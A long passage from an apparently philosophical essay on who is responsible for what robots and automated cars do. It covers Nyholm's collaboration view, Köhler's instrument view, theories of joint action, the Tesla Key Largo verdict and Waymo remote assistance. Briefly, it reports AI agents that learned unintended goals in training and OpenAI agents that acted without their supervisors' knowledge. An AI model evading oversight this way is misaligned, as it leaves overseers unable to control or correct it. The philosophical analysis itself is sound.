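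By this test, the car is like the child with the rake. The car doesn't decide to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers choose how much safety matters. A military robot likewise pursues its commanders' goals. Nyholm concludes that a small child can act individually but an automated car can't. He doesn't think this limit must apply to every robot, and suggests that people who want a robot companion might prefer one that acts more independently.

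The test is harder to apply when an activity has parts. Suppose the child drops her rake to help an elderly neighbour who has fallen over. The raking was her parent's idea, but helping the neighbour was hers. The delivery robot also interrupts its task, and if the hospital told it to stop for anyone on the floor, the hospital initiated the stop as well as the delivery. If the robot instead learned a goal in training that nobody intended, as one of the CoinRun agents did, and stopped because of it, it is less clear that anyone else initiated the stop. To apply Nyholm's test, we need to know what the robot was trying to achieve by stopping, and whether that goal came from the hospital.

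### Reasons put to one side

Nyholm doesn't object in principle to explaining agency through intentions and reasons, as Anscombe, Davidson and others do, but he thinks that with robots it is better to look first at what they can do. So his argument doesn't show whether robots act for reasons. He brings in reasons only for responsible agency, which involves discussing them. He can therefore agree with Purves and colleagues that robots aren't responsible without claiming that robots have no beliefs or desires.

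It also means his proposal supports only part of the idea that the team is the unit of moral agency. On his view, the nurse and the robot deliver the blood together, so the team is what acts. But the team has no beliefs or decisions of its own, and only its human members are responsible for what happens. Even the claim that the team acts is controversial. The philosopher Sebastian Köhler accepts that robots have supervised agency but denies that this makes them collaborators.

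Nyholm kept this position in his book *Humans and Robots* (2020). According to Sand's review of the book, *Sven Nyholm* (2020), Nyholm denies that robots have humanlike minds or are moral agents. To find out who is responsible for a robot, he still asks who supervises it, switches it on, monitors it and understands how it works. These questions concern people's relations to the robot, not the robot's own reasons.

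According to Sand, the book treats the question of whether robots are agents as partly normative and connected with how we should allocate responsibility. It recommends looking for acceptable ways to interpret robots as agents of some sort. Sand asks what we should do if the only acceptable interpretation is that a robot isn't an agent. The reasoning may also be circular, because in the article a robot's kind of agency is meant to help us work out who is responsible. If our views about responsibility help decide what kind of agency the robot has, that agency can't independently support those views.

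In another review, *Humans and Robots*, Durt (2022) agrees with Nyholm that human and robot agency are very different, but finds Nyholm's descriptions of humans and robots too vague to explain the difference. Nyholm writes that a robot's inner life is "robotic in nature". From this we can learn not to assume that the delivery robot thinks like a porter, but not whether it can take a patient's fall as a reason to stop.

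### The bank robbery

Nyholm's main example of unequal responsibility is an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. They are acting together, but the adult is the one we would hold responsible. So someone can be responsible for a joint activity while another agent does most of it.

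Nyholm then applies this to machines. If a traveller supervises a car in autopilot mode and would take over when necessary, the traveller is responsible, as Tesla claimed. If the car's makers monitor how it drives and keep updating it to suit their own judgements, the makers are mainly responsible, which fits Google's response. When officers set a military robot's goals and will stop using it if it doesn't achieve them, the officers are responsible. When designers also update the robot to match the officers' preferences, the question is how the two groups share responsibility. Nyholm thinks this is a much better question than whether there is a responsibility gap. A gap might arise if a robot magically appeared on a battlefield and joined the fighting, but people build real military robots and send them into battle.

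The robbery may be a misleading model for accidents, because the adult wanted the bank robbed, whereas nobody wanted the Tesla to hit the lorry. Suppose a father tells his daughter to rake the leaves and watches from the porch. She swings the rake round and hits a passing cyclist. The father initiated the activity and was supervising it, but whether he is to blame seems to depend on whether he could have foreseen the accident and had time to shout. If he couldn't have known, he may owe the cyclist an apology and compensation, but it would be strange to blame him as we blame the adult in the robbery. Matthias thought learning machines would often prevent people from meeting these conditions of knowledge and control.

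Nyholm could reply that people who use robots know the risk and accept it, like the person who uses the randomising machine. But this makes a commanding officer responsible for knowingly taking a risk, and she would be just as responsible if the robot were a tool rather than a collaborator.

### Which person?

When several people are involved with a robot, Nyholm proposes a set of questions to help find who is most responsible. In the hospital, the answers might be as follows:

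| Question | Answer for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Under whose supervision and control does it operate? | The nurse's |
| Who can start it, stop it or take over? | The nurse during a delivery, and the hospital, which can withdraw the robot |
| Whose preferences does its behaviour match? | The hospital's priorities and the manufacturer's idea of safe driving |
| Who is best placed to observe it? | The nurse, or staff who happen to be in the corridor |
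| Who understands, at least in outline, how it works? | The manufacturer, and perhaps the hospital's technicians |

Nyholm adds that ownership and people's roles matter. The hospital owns the robot, and the nurse has duties to patients whatever the robot does.

These answers are most useful once we know more about what happened. If the robot alerted the nurse and she ignored it, she is the obvious person to criticise for the blood arriving late. If she was helping another patient, as her job required, we would ask why the hospital had nobody else to respond. If last week's update made the robot stop for people who were only sitting on the floor, we would ask the manufacturer why it didn't test for that. In each case we also need to know what someone should have done differently, and none of the questions in the table covers this.

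de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that the questions can point to different people who aren't working together. Nyholm himself mentions a car whose owner chooses the destination while the manufacturer determines how the car gets there. De Jong describes this as two separate collaborations, one between the owner and the car and one between the programmers and the car. If the car crashes halfway to the shop, there is no shared human team to hold responsible. The software may also come from several groups with no common management.

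De Jong concludes that responsibility gaps can remain even after we have identified everyone involved. One reason is that we may be unable to trace who was responsible for what. This doesn't by itself show a gap, because someone can be responsible for a harm even if we never find out who. Her other reason is that everyone's small shares of blame may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. She draws on John Danaher's idea of a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. If the nurse, hospital and manufacturer all took reasonable care, their blame might add up to very little. But then it may be a mistake to think that someone ought to be to blame, just as nobody was to blame when Matthias's Mars vehicle was lost in a sandstorm.

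### A driver who looked away

After a crash in Florida, a jury divided fault between the driver supervising the car and its manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Expert Institute reports that McGee had also pressed the accelerator to exceed the speed limit, which disabled the cruise control's braking.

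In 2025, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. Singleton Schreiber, the law firm that represented the victims, says the jury faulted Tesla for allowing drivers to use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and for failing to monitor their attention adequately. The jury awarded $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's third of the compensation and all of the punitive damages come to the $243 million that DW reports.

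The verdict isn't final, because Tesla appealed after Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026. The victims' side argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the appeal court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

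The case supports Nyholm in one respect, since the jury divided fault between a person and a company and assigned none to the car. But it goes against his simple example of a traveller who is responsible because he supervises the car. As Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains, Autopilot is a driver assistance system that requires constant oversight, which McGee was supposed to provide and didn't. The jury blamed Tesla largely for how it had arranged the supervision, including where it let people use Autopilot and how it checked that they were watching. If Tesla did mislead McGee, he also didn't know how much supervision the car needed.

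Legal fault isn't the same as moral responsibility, and the verdict doesn't show that the car was anyone's collaborator. A jury could divide fault in the same way between someone who used a lawnmower carelessly and the company that left off its safety guard.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

McGee had a steering wheel and a brake pedal in front of him, whereas driverless taxis have nobody in the driver's seat. The companies that run them employ remote staff who can help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. They don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends them a question, and it can use or reject the answer.

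In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a reply to the US senator Edward Markey, Interiano (2026) describes a similar system for Aurora's driverless lorries. Aurora's staff can advise a lorry, much as dispatchers advise human drivers, but can't drive it. In letters published with Interiano's, Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers, and Tesla says that it lets remote staff take over one of its taxis as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, none of the seven companies that the senator wrote to would disclose how often their staff intervene.

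A parent supervising a child who is raking leaves watches the whole time and steps in when something looks wrong. At Waymo, by contrast, the software decides when to involve a person and whether to follow her advice, so she is more like a colleague on the phone than a supervisor. Nyholm can still say that the car serves other people's goals, since the passenger chose the destination and the company set the driving standards. He can also count the company as the supervisor, because its engineers monitor and update the cars. But on this reading, the company can supervise a car without anyone watching it.

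In January 2026, one of these exchanges went wrong in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children. The car sent remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. It was, but a staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

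Companies say their cars won't follow dangerous advice, but Markey's office thinks this incident casts doubt on that. The car had sent the question because its software couldn't reliably identify what its sensors were detecting, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. If the standard is that the human-machine system as a whole should track the relevant reasons, the system failed here, even though the car had stopped correctly and a person was available to help.

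It isn't obvious who was most responsible. The remote worker gave the wrong answer, but she hadn't started the trip or been watching the car, and she wasn't driving it. Waymo had decided that one person's "No" could be enough to send a car past a school bus. Nyholm's questions about whose preferences the car follows and who understands it point to the company as most responsible, which seems right. Whether the worker was also careless depends on what she could see and how long she had to look.

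California takes a similar approach. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that police can send a company a notice of violation when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. A bill in the state senate would limit how many cars one remote operator can monitor.

### When nobody can stop it in time

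Nyholm says his argument applies only to systems that people can control, at least indirectly, and can update or stop. He accepts that real responsibility gaps could arise if people lost control of a robot altogether. Such cases are no longer purely imaginary, since in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents acted without their supervisors' knowledge.

How much remains after this exclusion depends on what counts as control. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo stopped all its freeway driving in the United States, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas. California had just banned its cars from freeways because some had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company and the state could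 clearly stop the cars, but withdrawing a fleet after such incidents is a different kind of control from being able to stop one car before it reaches a construction zone.

Nyholm's argument covers nearly every commercial robot if control means being able to withdraw or update a machine eventually. It even covers the lift that stranded Matthias's executive, since the owner could have switched it off the next day. But this kind of control doesn't show that anyone could have prevented a particular harm. Being able to step in before the harm happens is a much clearer basis for holding people responsible, but a taxi that nobody is watching often won't be under control in this sense.

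Some of the cases that Nyholm excludes may not be responsibility gaps either. If the people who built a robot and switched it on knew that it might escape its supervisors, they took a risk, like the user of the randomising machine, and they can be responsible for that. If they had no way of knowing, it is harder to blame them, but this is also true when a supervised robot does something nobody could have foreseen.

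In the hospital, one nurse might have to supervise forty delivery robots from a desk. Suppose the alert about the fallen patient reaches her four minutes after the robot stops, when it is too late to get the blood to theatre on time. She is still the robot's supervisor by Nyholm's definition, and she could still tell it to continue. But she couldn't have prevented the delay, so we should ask whoever decided that one nurse could supervise forty robots why the blood was late.

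## Whether a person and a robot can act jointly

*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) argues that people use automated cars much as passengers use taxi drivers, whereas Nyholm describes the cars as people's collaborators. A taxi passenger chooses the destination and can tell the driver to stop, but the two don't drive home together. The driver drives, and the passenger uses his services to get home.

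Philosophers usually contrast acting together with acting side by side. In an example of Searle's, people sitting in a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each intends to reach the shelter, but they don't run there together. Dancers whose choreography ended with a run to that shelter could make the same movements, but they would be running there together. According to Köhler, all accounts of acting together agree that it requires a shared intention, but they disagree about what sharing one involves.

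### Bratman's conditions

Köhler thinks that the most promising account for Nyholm is one by the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman builds shared intentions out of the plans of individuals. On his account, Anna and Ben share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

1. Anna intends that they travel to Boston together, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do this partly by way of the other's intention.
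3. Each intends that they do this through subplans that mesh, and by responding to each other along the way.
4. Other things being equal, each will keep this intention if, but only if, the other does.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

In these conditions, "together" means only that they both make the trip, as two strangers on the same plane do, so the definition isn't circular. The second condition rules out Anna planning to get Ben to Boston by throwing him into the boot of her car. Subplans mesh if there is a way to carry them all out. Anna's and Ben's mesh if she plans to book the flights and he plans to book a hotel, but not if she plans to fly with him and he plans to take her by train. The fourth condition might hold because neither of them would enjoy the trip alone. It also explains how Anna can intend something that is partly up to Ben, since she can expect him to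 keep his intention as long as she keeps hers.

Köhler uses a version of the account without the fourth condition, and argues that an automated car can do its job without meeting even the first. When the passenger asks to go home, the car may intend only to reach her address, while she intends to use the car to get there. Neither has to intend that *they* drive home. The other conditions are about this intention, so the passenger and car then fail those too.

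Suppose engineers gave the car a goal that included her, such as both of them arriving by six. To meet the second condition, the car would have to aim to get her home partly through her own intention to go. However, it could achieve its goal of arriving by six equally well by locking the doors and driving her home against her will. It would come closer to meeting the third condition if it detected her plan to buy milk and chose a route past a shop, but she would also have to respond to the car's plans, and most passengers just read or sleep. For the fourth condition, the car gives up its goal if she cancels the trip but not if she silently changes her mind, so its goal depends on her commands and not on her intention. The fifth condition fails if she has never thought about whether the car has intentions.

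Köhler argues that supervision doesn't guarantee that a robot meets these conditions, and that designers rarely need to build robots that do, because people usually just want a machine to perform a service. He doesn't claim that no robot could ever meet them.

However, the passenger and the car may be acting together even though they fail the conditions. Köhler presents the conditions as necessary and sufficient, but Bratman claims in his lecture only that they are sufficient. He allows that other psychological mechanisms could also coordinate the partners' actions and plans and give them a framework for bargaining. So supervised robots don't automatically have the kind of shared intention Bratman describes, and anyone who thinks that they collaborate with people has to find another account that includes them.

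### Obligations, we-intentions and captains

Margaret Gilbert's account makes it even harder for a robot to be a partner. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she argues that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend "as a body" to do something. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), she uses joint commitment to explain why partners have obligations to each other and why each needs the others' agreement to leave early. If Anna went home in the middle of a walk with Ben without a word, he could complain that she had no right to.

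Köhler thinks only moral agents can have such obligations. Gilbert says they aren't moral obligations, but Köhler replies that they are similar enough to require the same capacities, since anyone who breaks them is open to criticism. The delivery robot doesn't seem to have the standing of a partner in Gilbert's sense. The hospital can withdraw it halfway through a delivery without its agreement, and the robot has no grounds for complaint.

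Bratman denies that obligations are essential to acting together. He imagines readers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, who insist that they owe each other nothing. They could still play in a string quartet, each adjusting to the others. He also doubts that partners always have obligations when one has coerced or deceived the other, or when they are doing something immoral. If he is right, a robot could be a partner without having obligations to anyone.

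Searle's account excludes robots for a different reason. His 1990 essay *Collective Intentions and Actions* argues that intentions of the form "we intend" are primitive, meaning that we can't analyse them into individuals' intentions. He also thinks the capacity for them is biological, and Köhler concludes that on this account current AI couldn't act jointly even in principle. That may not follow, because engineers can sometimes build a capacity that humans inherit. Köhler's other criticism, which doesn't depend on biology, is that if we-intentions are primitive, Searle's account gives us no informative test for whether a robot has one. If the delivery robot wrote "We are taking the blood to theatre", we couldn't tell whether it intended this or only produced the sentence.

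Another difficulty is that the nurse has authority over the robot, while Bratman developed his account for partners of roughly equal standing. *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro 2011) extends the account to groups with a chain of command. In Shapiro's example, friends sailing from New York to Nova Scotia appoint a captain because they had trouble coordinating on their last trip. She can negotiate with the others, but she can also make their plans mesh by giving orders. She intends the crew to adopt her orders as subplans and revise their other plans to fit. The crew intend to do so, and everyone knows of these intentions.

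Köhler points out that authority changes only how the partners' plans come to mesh. The captain and crew still have to intend that they sail to Nova Scotia. A robot might seem well suited to being one of the crew because it can obey every order, but it can do so without intending that they sail there.

### Robots as instruments

Köhler thinks people are responsible for what a robot does because they use it as an instrument, or supply it for others to use. An instrument can be an agent, as when people ride horses, keep cats to control pests, or use dogs to guard property and find drugs. Like automated cars, these animals can pursue goals under supervision, and we already have norms for breeding, training, selling and using them.

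Someone who supplies a police dog has to train it well enough for the work, make sure handlers can control it, and warn them about the risks. The handler mustn't set it on innocent people, use it for work it isn't trained for, or treat it in ways that make it more dangerous. If the dog bites a bystander, we can work out who is responsible by asking whether anyone broke these norms. Köhler thinks the norms for robots should be stricter, because people have more control over a robot's behaviour than over a dog's.

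Suppose the delivery robot brings the blood late because it stopped for someone who was just sitting on the floor. If the manufacturer knew the robot sometimes did this and didn't warn the hospital, the manufacturer is to blame. If it did warn the hospital, and the hospital kept using the robot for urgent blood without a backup, the hospital took too little care. If the hospital had taught the nurse to send a porter whenever the robot stopped for more than a minute, and she had time but didn't, she is at fault. If they all did what they should, Köhler would call the delay an accident rather than a responsibility gap.

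Köhler deals with unpredictable machines in the same way. People can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, but its moves don't hurt anyone. Like Nyholm, he holds people responsible if they choose to use a dangerous machine that they can't predict. If a well-tested robot does harm, it is like a reliable dog that bites, and responsibility depends on how great the risk was and how much care people took. For Köhler, it doesn't matter that the robot is an agent. He sees no relevant difference between using a dog and using a machine that isn't an agent, if each has a 5% chance of harming a bystander.

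This gives the same verdicts as Nyholm's view in the cases Nyholm discusses. Köhler even suggests that the adult in the bank robbery is responsible because he uses the child as an instrument. The two views also agree about the Key Largo crash. We can describe the driver and Tesla as the car's collaborators, or as a careless user and a company that let people use its product on unsuitable roads. Either description supports dividing the fault between the driver and Tesla.

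The instrument view has an advantage when the people involved don't work together. De Jong objected that a car's owner and its manufacturer may each collaborate with the car without forming a team. The instrument view doesn't require a team, just as a breeder and a handler can both be to blame for a dog bite even if they have never met. The view fits the remote worker at Waymo less well. She gave the wrong answer about the school bus, but she wasn't using the car for anything, so the care she owed depended on her job.

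The two views are most likely to differ on a machine that pursues a goal nobody gave it. If a police dog breaks off a search to chase a cyclist, then by Nyholm's test it isn't collaborating with its handler, because the chase wasn't her idea. She may still be to blame for letting it off the lead. Nyholm's argument doesn't cover the OpenAI agents that acted without their supervisors' knowledge in July 2026. On Köhler's view, we can still ask whether the company took enough care to contain them. Nyholm could also hold the company responsible for knowingly taking a risk, but that explanation wouldn't involve collaboration.

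### Lifting a piano

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, thinks robots can take part in something like joint action, but only when the action isn't morally significant. On his account, people act jointly when each does their part to achieve a shared end that depends on what the others do. Two people lifting a piano onto a truck are acting jointly, but two soldiers who happen to shoot at the same drone are not. Although both soldiers want to destroy the drone, either could do so alone.

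A robot could help a person lift the piano. Miller denies that robots have beliefs or intentions, so he doesn't think the robot would have an end. But its *function* could be to get the piano onto the truck, and the same event would then fulfil that function and achieve the person's end. He calls the robot's contribution a "doing" to distinguish it from an action. The nurse and the delivery robot could work together in this limited sense if she packed the blood and opened the fire doors while it carried the blood to theatre. A passenger who sleeps while her car drives is a less convincing example, since she does none of the driving.

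Miller says caring for patients and fighting a war are different, because robots can't recognise moral considerations or act for their sake. He says robots don't care about anything, and that caring involves emotions as well as beliefs. Engineers can only give them substitutes for moral concepts, such as a rule not to shoot people who have no weapon or aren't wearing a certain uniform. Such a rule might work in a conventional war, but not against spies and terrorists who dress as civilians.

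Miller thinks this also prevents robots from occupying many roles in institutions. A robot could have the job of moving furniture around a warehouse. But police officers and nurses have moral rights and duties and must justify their actions to those in authority over them, whereas a robot is only under someone's control. On this view, the delivery robot can do some of a porter's work but can't have a porter's duties to patients.

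Some people seem to take part in morally significant actions without acting for moral considerations. A porter might help lift an injured patient only because it is his job. Miller could reply that the porter is *able* to act for the patient's sake. But a small child who fetches the phone while her father gives first aid seems to help save someone's life, even if she is too young to understand what is at stake. We wouldn't hold her responsible if she brought the television remote instead. So if someone is unable to act for moral considerations, that seems a better reason to deny that they are responsible than to deny that they are taking part.

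Several of the objections to Purves and colleagues also apply to Miller's view of what robots can recognise, because it relies on similar claims about caring and rules. He says robots are "constitutively unable" to perform morally significant joint actions, but his analysis covers only existing robots.

### Joint action without a shared intention

A toddler can help her father put toys in a box, but she probably doesn't have intentions about his intentions. Some philosophers have therefore described simpler kinds of joint action. In "Joint Action and Development" (2012), Stephen Butterfill proposes that partners can share a goal instead of an intention. Roughly, both act towards the same goal, expect each other to do so, and expect to reach it through their combined actions. He offers this as an account of a second kind of joint action, alongside the kind Bratman describes. Elisabeth Pacherie's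 "Intentional Joint Agency: Shared Intention Lite" (2013) suggests that partners can see themselves as a team and work out what the team should do, which requires less understanding of other minds. Anna Strasser has argued that artificial systems could also take part in minimal forms of joint action.

Shapiro thinks that even adults can act jointly without a shared intention. In his example, Abel pays Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new. Baker will get his money whatever Charlie does, so when Charlie threatens to quit halfway through, Baker doesn't care. If Baker had intended that they paint the house, he would have done something, such as telling Abel or picking up a brush. But if Charlie stays and they finish, Shapiro thinks they have intentionally painted the house together. His view conflicts with Köhler's assumption that acting together always requires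 a shared intention.

What connects Baker and Charlie is a plan. On Shapiro's account, the members of a group intentionally do something together if:

1. They share a plan for doing it, meaning that someone designed the plan for them and they accept it.
2. Each of them intentionally follows their part of the plan.
3. They resolve conflicts peacefully and openly.
4. All of this is common knowledge.
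5. They succeed because they share the plan and follow their parts.

To accept a plan, one must commit to doing one's own part and letting the others do theirs. No one has to intend the joint result. Shapiro imagines asking his children to pick up their toys, with little confidence that they will. Each picks up toys to please him and hopes that the other won't. He thinks they have still tidied the room together.

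Köhler says in a note that this account won't help Nyholm, because supervision doesn't guarantee that a robot accepts a plan. That is true, but some robots might still accept one.

### The nurse and the delivery robot

Suppose that on each delivery the nurse packs the blood and opens the fire doors from her desk, while the robot chooses a route and carries the blood. Bratman's conditions would apply to them roughly as follows:

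| Condition | Nurse | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intends that they deliver the blood | Only if she sees the delivery as something they both do | Doubtful, because its goal is that the blood arrives |
| Intends to do so by way of the other's intention | Only if she thinks that the robot has one | No, because it needs the doors to open, whatever she intends |
| Intends that their subplans mesh and that they respond to each other | Yes, if she means to open the doors on its route | Partly, because it changes its route if she closes a corridor |
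| Keeps the intention if, but only if, the other does | Roughly, because she stops relying on the robot if it gives up | Only in response to her commands |
| Everything is out in the open | She can see its goal on a screen | Only if it represents what she intends and knows |

Some researchers have built robots that would do better on the last condition. In "An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution" (2016), Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami describe a robot that estimates what its human partner knows about their goals, plan and progress. If the person has been away or wasn't paying attention, the robot can tell them what they missed. A delivery robot like this could tell the nurse that it had changed its route if it thought she hadn't noticed.

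But a robot can model a person's plans without intending to act together with that person. A pickpocket also tries to work out where his victim is going and what she has noticed. Whether the robot intends to act jointly depends on how it uses the model. If the nurse forgot to open a door, a robot like Baker would just wait. A robot that reminded her, or found a route with fewer doors because she was busy, would be supporting her part as well as doing its own. It would then be more plausible to say that the robot intended that *they* deliver the blood.

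On Shapiro's account, the robot doesn't need such an intention. The hospital designed a plan in which the nurse and the robot each have a part, and the nurse can accept it even if she doesn't care whether the blood arrives. The robot does its part, leaves her free to do hers, and obeys her if their plans conflict. If it also represents enough of this arrangement to count as knowing about it, the two of them deliver the blood together.

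When the robot stops for the fallen patient, the hospital's plan determines whether stopping is part of what it and the nurse do together. If the plan tells the robot to stop for anyone on the floor, the robot is still doing its part. If the robot picked up this habit in training and nobody intended it to, it departs from the plan by stopping, and delaying the blood isn't something it and the nurse do together.

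Shapiro's conditions still require participants to *accept* a plan, to follow it *intentionally* and to *know* about it. Someone who doubts that a robot can do these things could replace these requirements with functions, as Miller does. But that makes it too easy to count as a partner. A vending machine's designers plan for the customer to pay and the machine to release a drink, and both do their parts. If that is all collaboration takes, we learn very little about who is responsible for what a robot does by calling it a collaborator.

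### Do partners need reasons?

Nyholm wanted to work out who is responsible for robots without first deciding whether they act for reasons. The debate about joint action makes this difficult, as the following argument shows:

1. A robot collaborates with a person only if they act jointly.
2. They act jointly only if the robot has intentions.
3. Only something that can act for reasons has intentions.
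4. So a robot collaborates with a person only if it can act for reasons.

Miller tries to avoid the second premise by appealing to joint doings, and Butterfill by appealing to shared goals. The third premise is also open to question. Anscombe holds that people can act intentionally for no reason and that animals have intentions. Someone who follows her might accept that a dog collaborates with a shepherd without deciding whether the dog has reasons. But they would still need grounds for thinking that a robot has intentions, and many arguments that robots can't have reasons are also arguments that they can't have intentions.

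Even if the argument succeeds, the robot wouldn't need *moral* reasons. Bratman says that partners can have different reasons for what they do together. The nurse might want the blood to arrive because the surgical patient needs it, while the robot's only reason is that theatre requested it. So even if robots can't act for moral reasons, it doesn't follow that they can't be partners.

Nyholm and Köhler both assume functionalism, so they can agree that the robot has intentions and disagree only about whether they are the kind needed for acting jointly. Purves and colleagues would deny that it has any. If they are right, the nurse and the robot weren't collaborating, so Nyholm can't explain her responsibility that way. Köhler's explanation would hardly change, because the norms for using dangerous things also apply to machines without intentions.

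## Whether a human-robot team can respond to reasons as a whole

If robots have no intentions, the nurse and the delivery robot can't share one. But organisations sometimes seem to act for reasons that none of their members has, so perhaps the team could act for a reason even if the robot alone couldn't. The team might also respond to reasons without being an agent, if all that takes is for the combined behaviour of the nurse and the robot to change when the reasons change.

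### A vote on whether to deliver

List and Pettit think that a group, like their cylinder robot, is an agent if it has beliefs and goals and acts on them. A group could form its beliefs by majority vote, but the resulting beliefs can be inconsistent even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

Suppose the robot has stopped beside the fallen patient. A nurse, a doctor and the robot vote on whether it should now take the blood to theatre. They all agree that it should if the patient is stable and the route is clear, and not otherwise.

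| | The patient is stable | The route is clear | Deliver now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Robot | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. A team that believed whatever most of its members believed would contradict itself.

Changing the number of votes needed doesn't help. If a statement needs two votes, we get the contradiction in the table. If one vote is enough, the team believes both that the patient is stable and that she isn't. If a statement needs all three votes, the team has no view on whether she is stable. Even a rule that adopted the minority's view would fail, because the team would then believe that the patient isn't stable, that the route isn't clear, and that the robot should deliver. List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002.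 Roughly, no procedure can always give a group complete and consistent views if it treats all members alike and settles every statement in the same way, by the votes on that statement alone.

If the team voted only on whether to deliver, the robot would stay where it is, but the team would have no reason for this that most members accept. The doctor would vote no because she thinks the route is blocked, and the robot would vote no because it classifies the patient as unstable. Most members disagree with each of these judgments.

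Alternatively, the team could vote on each of the two conditions and act on the results. The robot then delivers the blood because the patient is stable and the route is clear, although two of the three members think it shouldn't.

The reasons in this case could be the nurse's, since she accepts both conditions and the conclusion. But a team can also act on a set of considerations that no member accepts in full. Suppose the team adds a third condition, that theatre still needs the blood, and only the nurse doubts that it does. Each condition still has a majority of two to one, so the robot delivers the blood, even though all three members now think it shouldn't. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) explain in *Artificial agents* that List and Pettit think groups are agents in their own right partly because their procedures can lead them to do things that no member directly supports.

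A sceptic could answer that the team has no reasons and merely applies a formula to three people's opinions, or to two people's opinions and a robot's output. An online form that adds up answers doesn't act for reasons either. The claim that the team has reasons would be more plausible if the team could respond to the conflict, for example by asking the doctor to check the route again or by changing its rule after a bad result.

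Giving the robot a vote also doesn't show that it is a member of the group. We could replace the robot with a pulse monitor and a corridor camera, wired to two lights for "no" and "yes". The table would look the same, but we would describe the team as two people using instruments. The robot would have a better claim to membership if it could give reasons for its vote and change that vote when the doctor pointed out that the patient's pulse had recovered.

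### Can a mixed group be to blame?

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox defends the idea of group agents with both human and AI members. The paper begins with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite knowing the risk. Many people deserve blame for what they did, but each person's share might be very small, and Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state as a group was fully culpable for the harm.

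On this view, an agent can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. Dogs have none, and many philosophers think current AI systems don't either. A company can grasp moral matters through its members. If Boeing's staff recognise that it was wrong to cut corners on safety, Boeing can act on this by hiring more experienced inspectors. It wouldn't lose this ability just because AI systems took over some of its jobs. But Storrs-Fox thinks that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could have applied its moral grasp to that action, and that this requires humans to play an appropriate role in bringing it about.

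The voting team shows that a human majority isn't enough to make a team respond to reasons as a whole. The nurse and the doctor cast two of the three votes, but they vote only on factual questions, and the rule determines the decision from those votes. If nobody can object when the rule produces a terrible decision, it is doubtful that the team can use its members' moral understanding. Letting a single nurse overrule the result might make more difference than giving two people votes.

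Storrs-Fox argues that the human members of a mixed group may not be a group agent by themselves, so we may not be able to blame them as a group and leave the machines out. The left-handed employees of a company don't usually have goals of their own as a group, and they wouldn't acquire any if AI systems replaced all the right-handed employees. So the mixed group may be the only group agent.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reach the opposite conclusion, denying that humans and robots can form hybrid agents that are morally responsible for what they do. They also point out that when a machine is unpredictable, its designers, owners and users may lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires as a group as well as individually. This problem is serious when nobody could have known what the machine would do, but less so when each person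 knew something relevant, such as an engineer who knew that the robot stopped needlessly and a nurse who knew that the operating theatre had no spare blood. An organisation can arrange for such people to talk to each other, and it may be at fault if it doesn't.

Hakli and Mäkelä are partly replying to Hanson (2009), who argues that "extended agencies", made up of people and the things they use, can be morally responsible. Hanson takes a consequentialist view of moral responsibility and treats it as a kind of causal responsibility. On this view, if the nurse, the robot and the alarm system together made the blood late, the combination is responsible. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, similarly describe agency in therapy as something people and machines produce together.

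Hanson's approach makes sense if we hold things responsible only to get better results, because we may have to change the whole combination to prevent the next delay. But if Hanson's view doesn't distinguish Semler's patch of ice from whoever forgot to grit the path, it leaves out what most people mean by blame.

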